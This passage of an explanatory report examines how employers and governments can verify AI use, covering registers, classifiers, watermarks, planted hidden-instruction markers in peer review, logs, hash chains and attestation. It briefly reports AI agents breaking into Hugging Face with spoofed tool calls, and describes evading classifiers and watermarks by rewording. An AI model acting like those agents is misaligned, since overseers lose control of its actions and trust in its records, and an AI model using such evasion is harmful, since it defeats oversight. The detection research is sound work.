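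The reliability of these reports also depends on whether an honest answer brings a penalty. Britain's old rules largely prohibited solely automated decisions of this kind, so an employer that admitted to making them might have been admitting to a violation. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act took effect, most employers can admit to them and add the safeguards. The law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) expects many employers with large volumes of applications to do this, because meaningfully reviewing every candidate is so demanding. The change should reduce deliberate misreporting. It will do less to prevent unintentional misreporting, as in the case study, where the employer doesn't know that its manager only glances at the red candidates.

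### What governments know about their own AI

Some governments require departments to list their AI systems in a register, which is usually public. This should be easier for departments than for private employers, because departments have less reason to fear that publishing will lead to a lawsuit, and a national auditor can question them.

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they used, and reported the answers in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). The organisations listed 433 systems they were using or had used. Only 5 per cent of these, or about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register.

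The low number of registrations overstates the failure, because departments did not have to register every system, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The Court of Audit also counted 167 of the 433 systems as experimental and 141 as terminated. DutchNews (2024) gives the number in regular use as 120. With only 22 systems registered, the register still covered at most 18 per cent of those in regular use.

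The auditors had no independent list to compare with the register. According to *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), the 433 systems were also self-reported, although the auditors interviewed 11 of the organisations in depth. The list that organisations gave the auditors was about twenty times as long as the public register. Some systems may have been missing from both.

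Departments also assessed the risks of their own systems, rating most as minimal and 30 as high. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed out that they had an incentive to choose the lowest category, because systems in it do not have to meet all the requirements. One organisation gave the auditors a different reason for its low ratings. It said it had provisionally put relatively simple AI in the "minimal" category and expected to reclassify some systems when it did the work properly.

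The Dutch register has since grown, from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The 5 per cent figure cannot be updated from these counts, because they include algorithms of all kinds from all levels of government, and nobody has counted how many such algorithms exist. The city of Eindhoven had 6 descriptions, while Asten, a much smaller municipality nearby, had 13. Asten may use more algorithms, report them more thoroughly or divide them into more entries.

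The way officials group algorithms affects the count. In a 2025 letter to parliament, the Dutch government reported that the tax administration had 84 algorithms in category B and none in category A, the high-risk category. The tax administration had dealt with 39 of the 84, combining some into single entries, and published 35 entries. Parliament had passed several motions about the register's slow progress, and the government reported that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

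US federal agencies must keep an inventory of their AI "use cases", or applications of AI to particular needs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the tax service's inventory in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The list had grown from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Some of this growth came from better reporting. The service had started 43 of the use cases before August 2022 but did not enter them in its internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it did not list the tool until June 2025.

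GAO found at least one problem in 62 of the entries, about half the total. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic information about their status, such as whether they were in operation. One entry combined a program that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code. GAO thought these should be separate entries, while the tax service argued that they were parts of one use case. Federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model, a common statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024, so the count could fall even if agencies kept using the same models.

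The omissions were more serious. Criminal investigators at the tax service used several AI tools to gather online information for their cases, and none was in the inventory. The inventory also omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. The officials responsible for that contract said they had not known that ID.me was using AI, so even an honest report from them would have left it out.

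Accurate registers also need staff. The team that managed the inventory lost more than three quarters of its people in 2025. It stopped reviewing the quality of entries and accepted incomplete ones, reasoning that partial information was better than none. The public sees even less, because the tax service could withhold 65 of the 126 use cases as sensitive or as exempt research.

The Small Business Administration, another federal agency, did not publish an AI inventory until March 2026, although the requirements date back to 2020. GAO reports in a separate publication with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the agency's officials could not determine why there had been no earlier inventories, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

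In 2026 the New York state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that New York City had no complete inventory of the AI its agencies used, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesman replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools, but that report could still have left some out.

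In February 2024, the British government made it mandatory for central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the website in January 2025. That figure is old, and some tools are exempt from publication. As with the Dutch register, readers can't tell from the number of records what share of the tools they cover.

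### What employees tell their employers

An employer can report only the AI use it knows about, and it often relies on staff to disclose theirs. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, found that 57 per cent of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. The true share may be higher, because some people who hide their AI use at work may not admit it in a survey. The figure also groups minor uses, such as correcting a paragraph, with more consequential ones, such as choosing between two job candidates.

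People may have good reason not to disclose their AI use. In thirteen experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that participants consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. The people and organisations judged included professors, managers, analysts and investment funds. The result held for different wordings of the disclosure, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory.

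But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Whether disclosing protects trust therefore depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter would lose 10 points of her manager's trust by disclosing and 15 if someone exposed her. On average, she would keep more trust by disclosing only if the chance of exposure were above 10 in 15, or about 67 per cent. Few recruiters who use a chatbot on a private phone would put the chance that high. The experiments measured first reactions rather than trust over years of working together. An employer that treats AI use as normal could also reduce the loss of trust from disclosure.

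An employer can also ask in a way that protects whoever answers. In a method called randomised response, each employee secretly tosses a coin before answering whether she has used AI on applications without permission. If it lands heads, she says yes whatever the truth. If it lands tails, she answers honestly. A yes does not incriminate anyone, because it may only mean that the coin landed heads. If *p* is the share of employees who have done it, then on average:

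**Share answering yes = ½ + *p*/2**

If 65 per cent answer yes, *p* is about 30 per cent. With 1,000 employees, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Some people may still say no when the coin toss requires a yes, which makes the estimate too low. The method also needs far more people than the three recruiters in the example, and by design it cannot show which of them used AI.

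### How a register can still help

Self-reporting is still useful despite these gaps. Registers take less work than inspections. An official can fill in an entry in a few hours, while GAO's audit of the tax service took nearly two years. A register can also help the organisation that keeps it. Two units of the tax service built separate AI tools to analyse the same tax form, and officials from one unit said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner.

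A register also commits an organisation to a statement that someone can later show to be false. Suppose the employer with 10,000 applications a month declares that an AI ranks them and that a recruiter reviews every one. If an inspector finds 8,080 files that nobody opened, the employer has made a false declaration and must explain it. If it had declared nothing, it could argue that it didn't think the rule applied.

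Lawmakers could get more from self-reporting by requiring every employer that believes the rule does not cover it to file a nil return, a signed statement giving the reason. The 23 employers that told Consumer Reports the law did not apply came close to doing this. An inspector could easily compare a claim to use no ranking software with the employer's invoices. A claim that recruiters give the score little weight would be harder to check, but the inspector would at least know what to ask about. The drawback is that small employers with no software would also have to file, unless the law exempted them.

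Purchasing records are a useful check on a register because different people often keep the two. About 80 per cent of the tax service's AI use cases involved some contracting. GAO suggested searching existing contracts for signs of AI, which the service had not done systematically. The service's procurement officials warned that a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology. However, an official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible. The service also had contract software with an AI search function, and this software was listed in the inventory.

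Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many systems are missing from both. Suppose an agency's register contains 40 AI systems and a search of its contracts finds 30, of which 24 (80 per cent) are in the register. If the register also contains 80 per cent of all the agency's systems, the total is 40 divided by 0.8, or 50. The two lists together name 46 systems, so about four are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch.

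The calculation assumes that a system missing from the register is as likely to appear in the contracts as any other. The ID.me case suggests that it is less likely. If a contract does not mention AI, the officials who manage it may not know to register the system, and a keyword search of the contracts may miss it too. The overlap between the lists then makes the register look more complete than it is. A recruiter's free chatbot account would not appear in the contracts, and the recruiter may have good reason not to report it.

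## Can AI use be detected from the finished work?

Suppose an employer requires its recruiters to write a short reason for each rejection in their own words, and one recruiter gets hers from a private chatbot account. The account may not appear in any contract or register, but an inspector can still examine the reasons. The inspector could run them through a text classifier, which looks for typical AI wording. The inspector could also check for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the provider may have built into the chatbot's choice of words, or for a phrase that the inspector may have planted for the chatbot to repeat.

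### Text classifiers

A text classifier uses a text's wording to estimate the likelihood that an AI system wrote it. Its developers train it on many examples of human and AI writing, then choose a threshold above which it flags a text. The AI conference NeurIPS used a commercial classifier, Pangram, to screen submissions. According to NeurIPS (2026), Pangram divides a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it rates as more than 75 per cent likely to contain AI text.

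The best classifiers now make few mistakes on texts written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI system. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the classifier Pangram with general-purpose AI models, which they simply asked who had written each text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One co-author works at Pangram, but two university teams also found very low error rates on unedited human texts.

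Those teams then tested what happens when AI edits a person's writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used peer reviews, which are researchers' assessments of one another's papers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts, the short summaries at the start of papers. The table shows how many texts Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, flagged as AI. The human texts all predate ChatGPT.

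| Who wrote the text | Peer reviews (Saha and colleagues): Pangram / GPTZero | Abstracts (Karr and colleagues): Pangram / GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| A person, with AI editing | 3.1% / 3.4% | 64.4% / 37.6% |
| An AI system | 98.3% / 95.8% | 97.4% / 84.3% |

The results for edited texts probably differ so much because the studies asked for different kinds of editing. Saha and colleagues told the AI to keep the structure and content, and counted only the texts that a classifier labelled "AI", not "Mixed". Karr and colleagues asked for better prose that sounded more human, and counted every text that scored at least 50 per cent. A rule that lets recruiters "polish" their reasons could allow either kind of editing.

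People can also disguise AI text, though how well this works depends on the tool. Karr and colleagues used a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to evade classifiers, and the classifiers then flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the AI rewrites. In that test, someone who openly had an AI improve her own writing was more likely to be flagged than someone who had it write everything and then disguised the result. Saha and colleagues disguised AI reviews by a different method, and Pangram still labelled 93 per cent of them "AI" or "Mixed".

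Short texts are harder to classify. NeurIPS ran Pangram on ten papers that ChatGPT had written. Pangram flagged all of the text when it used its usual windows, but only 62 per cent when it used windows of about 50 words. A recruiter's reason for rejecting a candidate would seldom be longer than 50 words.

### How often a flag is right

Even with an accurate classifier, most flags can be wrong if few of the texts come from AI. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If an inspector runs it on 10,000 texts, of which 100 come from AI, it will flag about 90 AI texts and 99 human ones.

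| | 10% of texts are AI-written | 1% of texts are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Human texts flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

If *p* is the share of texts that are AI-written, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then:

**Share of flags that are right = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)**

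When AI texts are rare, the share of flags that are right depends mostly on *f*, the rate at which human texts are falsely flagged. Carbon falsely flags about one in 10,000 human texts, so 99 per cent of its flags would be right even if only 1 per cent of the texts came from AI. With the best classifiers, the base-rate problem is therefore nearly solved for texts written wholly by a human or wholly by AI.

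The problem returns if a rule permits some AI editing. Suppose recruiters may use AI only to polish their reasons, and they polish half of the 10,000 but have a chatbot write another 100. At the rates that Saha and colleagues found, Pangram would flag 98 of the 100 AI-written reasons and 155 of the 5,000 polished ones, so about three in five flags would fall on recruiters who had followed the rule. Published estimates can also count AI-edited text as AI-generated. Pangram's makers claimed that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another AI conference, but Saha and colleagues think this figure probably includes reviews that people had written with some AI help.

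False flags also accumulate when one person writes many texts. A recruiter who writes 3,000 reasons a month would receive about 30 false flags from a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes the same effect for university applicants, who submit several essays each. The study could not estimate how many AI essays the classifiers had missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. An inspector would have the same difficulty with recruiters.

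Running a second classifier is of limited help, because comparing the two sets of results cannot show which classifier is right when they disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two classifiers disagreed about 118 articles, of which 108 were labelled AI by Pangram and human by GPTZero. An inspector who required both to label an article AI would therefore make fewer accusations.

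NeurIPS combined its classifier scores with other evidence. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Of 969 submissions, the organisers rejected 178:

- 77 because Pangram flagged at least 90 per cent of the text;
- 79 because it flagged at least 80 per cent and there were other warning signs, such as an author with several suspicious papers;
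- 22 because it flagged at least half and the authors had denied using AI or had not declared whether they did.

The organisers requested version histories for another 123 papers, including a draft of each from before the AI edits, to check whether the AI had added new substance.

Before deciding, the organisers tried each permitted kind of editing on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none. Ten passages are too few to rule out false flags. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3 per cent of such passages, all ten would still come back clean about three times in four. But the rejected papers had flags on at least half their text, which is unlikely to happen by chance if errors are independent. Saha and colleagues point out that errors may not be independent, since an author whose natural style resembles AI writing could trigger flags throughout a paper.

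### Statistical watermarks

A provider can make its system's text easier to recognise by watermarking it. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and several words would often do equally well. In one common design, the system uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, differently at each step, and slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green words.

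A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text. A watermarked text of the same length might have 140, a number that a person would reach by chance less than once in 100 million texts. Unlike a classifier, the test needs no examples of human writing, because the key determines how many green words to expect by chance.

Editing weakens the signal by replacing the system's word choices with the editor's. If the recruiter rewrites half of the text, the expected number of green words falls to about 120, and about 0.3 per cent of human texts would contain at least that many by chance. Having another AI system reword the text can remove most of the pattern. The signal is also weaker in short texts, even unedited ones. If 28 of the 40 words in a reason for rejection are green, the proportion is the same as in the longer text, but nearly 1 per cent of human texts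 of that length would contain at least as many by chance.

The provider also has to add the watermark before anyone uses the system, and someone with the key has to run the test. An inspector who finds no watermark cannot conclude that a person wrote the text, because the text may have come from a system that doesn't add one. A recruiter who runs a freely downloadable model on her own computer can usually switch the watermark off.

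Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and older systems must comply by 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

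The marking duty in Article 50(2) should make more text detectable, but only if the marks survive. A mark in a file's hidden data disappears when a recruiter copies the text into another program, and a mark in the choice of words weakens as she edits. The article also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, so reasons that a recruiter wrote herself and polished with AI might carry no mark.

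### Planted markers and the ICML case

Whoever supplies a document can plant a marker in it without the AI provider's help. They hide text in the document, for example in white letters on a white page, that instructs any AI system reading it to include a particular phrase in its answer. If the phrase turns up in the finished work, someone probably gave the document to an AI system and copied the output.

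Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, explain why the phrase should be random. If organisers looked for typical AI phrases instead, a reviewer who naturally wrote that way would be falsely accused every time. With a random phrase, the organisers know in advance how likely a human reviewer is to match it by chance, whatever the reviewer's writing habits. One of the paper's markers is an opening phrase with 1,200 possible versions, which could produce about eight chance matches in 10,000 human reviews. Another is an invented citation, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)", with 109,989 possible versions and fewer than 0.1 expected matches in the same number of reviews. AI systems included the citation in 98.6 per cent of the reviews they wrote, and over 94 per cent of marked reviews kept their marker after another AI system paraphrased them.

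The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this method in 2026 to enforce a ban on AI use by reviewers. Its researchers were divided over such use, so the organisers introduced two policies, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. The conservative policy banned large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The permissive policy let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or accepted either policy, and it exempted inadvertent use in ordinary tools such as spell-checkers and search engines. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, reviewers who broke the rules could have their own papers rejected.

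For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction to use both. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews under the ban, written by 506 people, contained the phrases. A person checked every case. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that even one of all the reviews under the ban would contain the phrases by coincidence. They removed the 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. They also expelled 51 people who had the phrases in more than half of their reviews.

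This is strong evidence against the people caught, but the method missed many others. It worked only if a reviewer uploaded the marked file and copied the answer without removing the phrases, and reviewers could read about the method for almost the entire review period. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, later surveyed reviewers anonymously, excluding those the organisers had already caught. Of the respondents under the ban, 22.5 per cent admitted using an LLM. About 11,000 people had reviewed under the ban, so if the respondents were typical, some 2,400 more had broken it and the markers had caught about one violator in six. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, Pangram classified only about half as human-written, though it may have mislabelled some of the others.

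The markers also appeared in 2.9 per cent of reviews under the permissive policy, about twice the rate under the ban. The organisers took no action on these reviews because the policy allowed reviewers to upload papers and polish their text with AI. The markers showed that an LLM had processed the paper, but not whether the criticism came from the LLM or the reviewer.

Hidden instructions can also lead reviewers to falsely suspect a paper's authors of misconduct. NeurIPS planted them in 2026 as well, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found one when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers and at first rejected the paper. He later criticised the organisers for treating reviewers as suspects.

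An inspector could use the method in recruitment by submitting an invented applicant's CV with a hidden instruction telling a chatbot to use a particular phrase. If the phrase then appeared in the recruiter's written reason, it would reveal that she had used a chatbot, even on a private account that left no company record. If the employer openly used AI summaries, as in case B, the phrase might only show that the recruiter had copied from a summary she was allowed to read.

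### Estimating the share of AI-assisted texts

An inspector who can't tell which texts involved AI may still be able to estimate how many did. AI systems use some words, such as "delve" and "crucial", more often than people do. Suppose one of these marker words appears in 1 per cent of human texts, 5 per cent of AI-assisted ones and 2 per cent of a sample. If *p* is the share of the sample that is AI-assisted, then:

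**2% = *p* × 5% + (1 − *p*) × 1%**

This gives *p* = 25 per cent.

The same word would be poor evidence against any individual. In a sample of 10,000, it would appear in 125 of the 2,500 AI-assisted texts and 75 of the 7,500 human ones. If the inspector accused everyone who used it, more than a third of her accusations would be wrong, and she would miss 2,375 AI-assisted texts. To estimate the share of AI-assisted texts, she only has to subtract the number of human texts she would expect to contain the word, without knowing which ones they are.

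With 10,000 texts, the estimate could be off by up to about seven percentage points either way by chance. A change in how people write could cause a larger error. If people picked up the word from AI texts and its rate in human writing rose to 1.5 per cent, the true share would be 14 per cent, and an inspector who still used the old rate would overestimate that share by 11 percentage points.

Researchers began applying this logic to scientific writing soon after ChatGPT's release. Saha and colleagues report that Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of the review text at four AI conferences. Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that AI had helped to write at least 13.5 per cent of those from 2024, according to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026).

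Estimates based on word frequency depend on which words are counted. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) took the fastest yearly growth in the use of various words between 2017 and 2022, projected it forward to 2024, and counted the papers above that projection. For one set of words, the projection was about 424,000 papers and the actual count was 846,000, a surplus equal to 7 per cent of that year's papers. The set whose use had changed most gave a surplus of about 12 per cent.

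Later estimates are higher. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) put the AI-assisted share of engineering abstracts at 15.3 per cent in 2024 and 26.9 per cent in 2025. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) found that 89 per cent of open-access biomedical papers showed an excess of AI-associated words by the end of 2025. The two studies probably differ partly because the biomedical one used full papers, which offer many more opportunities for AI help than abstracts do. AI editing can introduce the same words, so the biomedical figure doesn't mean that AI wrote 89 per cent of the papers.

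The employer's inspector could apply the method to the reasons for rejection if she had some written before the recruiters used chatbots. Each of the three recruiters writes thousands of reasons a month, so she could even estimate a separate share for each. Each estimate would then be evidence about one person, but it could be wrong if that recruiter's style had changed for some other reason.

### Decisions that contain no AI text

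All these methods detect text that an AI system generated or altered, but they can't detect whether someone relied on its advice. In case C, an applicant whom the system ranked 4,000th receives the same standard letter as someone whose application a recruiter read and rejected. Conversely, if a recruiter reads a file, decides to reject the applicant and asks a chatbot to phrase the reason, a classifier may flag the text even though she made the decision without AI.

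The ICML reviewers also used AI in ways that may not leave any AI wording in a review. Two thirds of those who reported using LLMs had used them to understand the paper, and one respondent admitted that an LLM had sometimes influenced the final judgement. The scores did not reveal AI use either. The organisers had randomly moved some papers from the permissive policy to the ban. Kim and colleagues found that these papers averaged 3.31 out of 6 and had an acceptance rate of 27.0 per cent, compared with 3.32 and 26.5 per cent for the papers that stayed under the permissive policy.

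Desai and colleagues tried to detect AI ideas separately from AI wording, and included texts that people had written in their own words from an AI system's ideas. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98 per cent of these texts, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30 per cent. But these texts were stories, which contain events and an order of telling that a model can examine. A recruiter who writes "insufficient experience" because an AI system ranked a candidate low has taken only a verdict from the system, and a colleague who had read the whole file might have written the same words.

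## What can logs and inspections of computer systems prove?

The software that handled a job application might show whether an AI system rejected the applicant, even if the wording of the rejection does not. Such software can log each step automatically. An inspector can then examine the log, the program that wrote it and the computer that ran the program.

### One application in the log

Suppose a nurse applies to the employer in case D. The system recommends rejecting her, and a recruiter approves the recommendation with a click. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, expects a log to identify the system, time, input, output and operator, along with any risk flags. A slightly more detailed log might contain these entries:

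| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The nurse's CV and the job description | Whether AI was used: the system received her data |
| Model version | Screening model 4.2 | Whether AI was used, and which system |
| Output | "Reject", 31 points out of 100 | Whether AI was used and, beside the final result, how much the output counted |
| Time shown | 10:41:07 | How much the output counted: the recommendation appeared before the recruiter acted |
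| Human action | Recruiter 2 clicked "approve" at 10:41:09; CV not opened | Whether she could and would have decided otherwise: she had a second button, but took two seconds |
| Final result | Rejection sent at 10:45:00 | How much the output counted: the result matched it |

The first three entries are good evidence that the employer used AI. They also let an inspector run the same version on the same CV and check the score.

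The recruiter's decision matched the AI's recommendation, but that does not prove the recommendation caused it. However, she clicked two seconds after the recommendation appeared and never opened the CV, so unless she had read it elsewhere, she had little else to base her decision on. A log can therefore be strong evidence that nobody reviewed an application, but it is much weaker evidence that somebody did, because a person can open a file without reading it.

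The log also doesn't show whether the recruiter could have refused. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a list of actions and times cannot establish that a person could have intervened. That depends on whether the person had the authority and enough time when the decision was made. The nurse's log would need to show what permissions the recruiter had at 10:41 and whether she could still have stopped the letter before it went out at 10:45.

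Janssen claims that a record can support a legal finding only if it links events to legal categories and to each other. For instance, the inspector needs to know that "approve" was the final decision, and that the recruiter's authority was valid when she clicked it. Adding entries without this information would help less and less. Janssen plans to test the claim by giving three expert panels different versions of the same records, but has not yet reported results.

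*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes logging who owned the final decision, when oversight took place, and how the system's declared role compared with its observed one. In case D, the employer might declare that the system "advises recruiters" while its recommendations match 99 per cent of outcomes. The software can calculate this match rate, but, as with a low override rate, an inspector would need other evidence, such as seeded cases, to tell whether the recruiters were paying attention.

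Some logs do not identify the recruiter. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that added logging partly to prepare for the AI Act. Its log records which customer organisation used the system, but not which person. An inspector with such a log could see that an employer approved 3,000 rejections in an afternoon, but not whether one recruiter or three approved them.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several AI agents share a task, no single log records the whole decision. If one agent summarises the nurse's CV, another scores the summary and a third drafts the letter, the inspector has to join three logs to find that the first agent left out her specialist course.

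### Logging duties in the AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act cover the logs of high-risk systems, such as tools for ranking job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act requires outcomes such as traceability, not a particular design (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026).

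The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must identify the people who verified the results. Article 12 does not expressly require this for recruitment, so the employer's log might comply without naming the recruiter.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise (European Commission's *Article 26*). At 10,000 applications a month, the employer would always have records of at least 60,000 applications. But if a nurse complains after eight months, the employer may have lawfully deleted her entry.

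For recruitment, these duties start on 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk duties. Under the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will cover a system already on the market or in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring the systems they use into compliance.

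A private employer could therefore install a ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without taking on these duties. Deciding whether later updates amounted to a significant change could be as hard as it was with the eleven versions of the recruitment software.

### How chained hashes reveal altered records

A log is poor evidence if the employer can edit it after receiving a complaint. Cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from any data, make such editing detectable. Mittelsteadt (2021) describes their key properties in *AI Verification*, a study of arms control for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The same data always produce the same hash, and a tiny change produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data or find other data with the same hash.

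A chain of hashes protects the order of the entries as well as their content:

1. The software hashes the first entry.
2. It combines that hash with the second entry and hashes the result.
3. It repeats this for each new entry, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.
4. Each night, the employer sends the latest hash to an outside body, such as the regulator.
5. An inspector later recalculates the chain from the employer's log and compares it with the hashes that the outside body holds.

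If *H* is the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is:

**hashₙ = *H*(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)**

Suppose the employer changes "CV not opened" to "CV opened" in the nurse's entry. The hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. The employer can recalculate them all in seconds, but they will not match the ones the regulator already holds. The inspector can find the first night on which the hashes differ and question that day's entries. The regulator can provide this protection without seeing the applicants' data.

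The chain cannot reveal changes the employer made before that night's hash left the building, or an entry that was false from the start. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, make the same point about digital signatures on records of AI agents' work. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true or complete.

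Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a gate that holds back an AI agent's work if its record is missing or can't be verified. They also want to keep the logs out of the agents' reach. They cite a review of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Kainan and Hershman's paper reports no results from using the gate.

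An employer could apply the idea by setting its mail server to block any rejection without a matching log entry. The inspector could then compare totals. If applicants received 9,000 rejections and the log contains 8,940, someone rejected 60 people outside the system.

### Proving which program ran

An honest log may still name the wrong program. The employer could record "screening model 4.2" while running a modified version that penalises career breaks. To rule this out, an inspector could ask for an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware or software about what program ran. With a suitable chip, it works roughly as follows:

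1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the program starts, the chip calculates its hash.
3. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, so that the employer cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash together with the number.
5. The inspector confirms with the manufacturer's public certificate that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

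The hash shows which program the chip loaded, but not whether the program is fair. To know that, the inspector must have examined version 4.2 beforehand or trust someone who did. Every update changes the hash, whether it corrects a typo or adds a button for approving rejections in batches of 50, so someone has to examine each new version.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can run code both parties have approved without revealing sensitive data to either. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. But an attacker may not need a state's resources. In October 2025, researchers reported using an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from up-to-date machines with equipment costing less than $1,000.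 The attack requires physical access, which an employer has if it runs the software on its own servers. Attestation is more convincing when a cloud company with no stake in the hiring runs the machines.

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model produced an output, without relying on a secret inside a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a kind of hash that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the provider from changing it unnoticed. For each decision, it then produces a proof that the committed model gave that output for that input. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the model. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that treated the details of its scoring as a trade secret, could in principle have proved that it scored everyone with the same model, but the woman who was refused a loan would not have learned from the proof why she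 got her score.

These proofs take a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, reported that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, small by today's standards, took just under 15 minutes on a graphics processor. At that rate, proofs for 10,000 applications would take up to 2,500 hours, or most of a month on four processors. The model can process a CV in about a second, so proving the result takes hundreds of times as long as producing it. Newer methods may be faster, and a simple scoring formula would take far less computing to prove, but proving every answer from a leading chatbot would probably still be too expensive.

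### The completeness problem

Suppose the employer's log is complete and unaltered, and an attestation confirms that the recruitment software contains no AI. A recruiter then photographs ten CVs on her screen, asks a chatbot on her phone to choose the best two, and enters its choices as her own. The log shows that she opened ten files, spent four minutes on each and made ten decisions. Every entry is true, but an inspector who concluded from the log that she had decided without AI would be wrong.

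This is the completeness problem. A sound log of one channel is evidence about that channel only, so to prove that nobody used AI, an inspector would need to cover every channel through which AI could have reached the recruiter. Chained hashes and zero-knowledge proofs do not help, because they protect or confirm only what the software recorded. Comparing letters with log entries does not help either, because the recruiter sends her rejections through the proper system.

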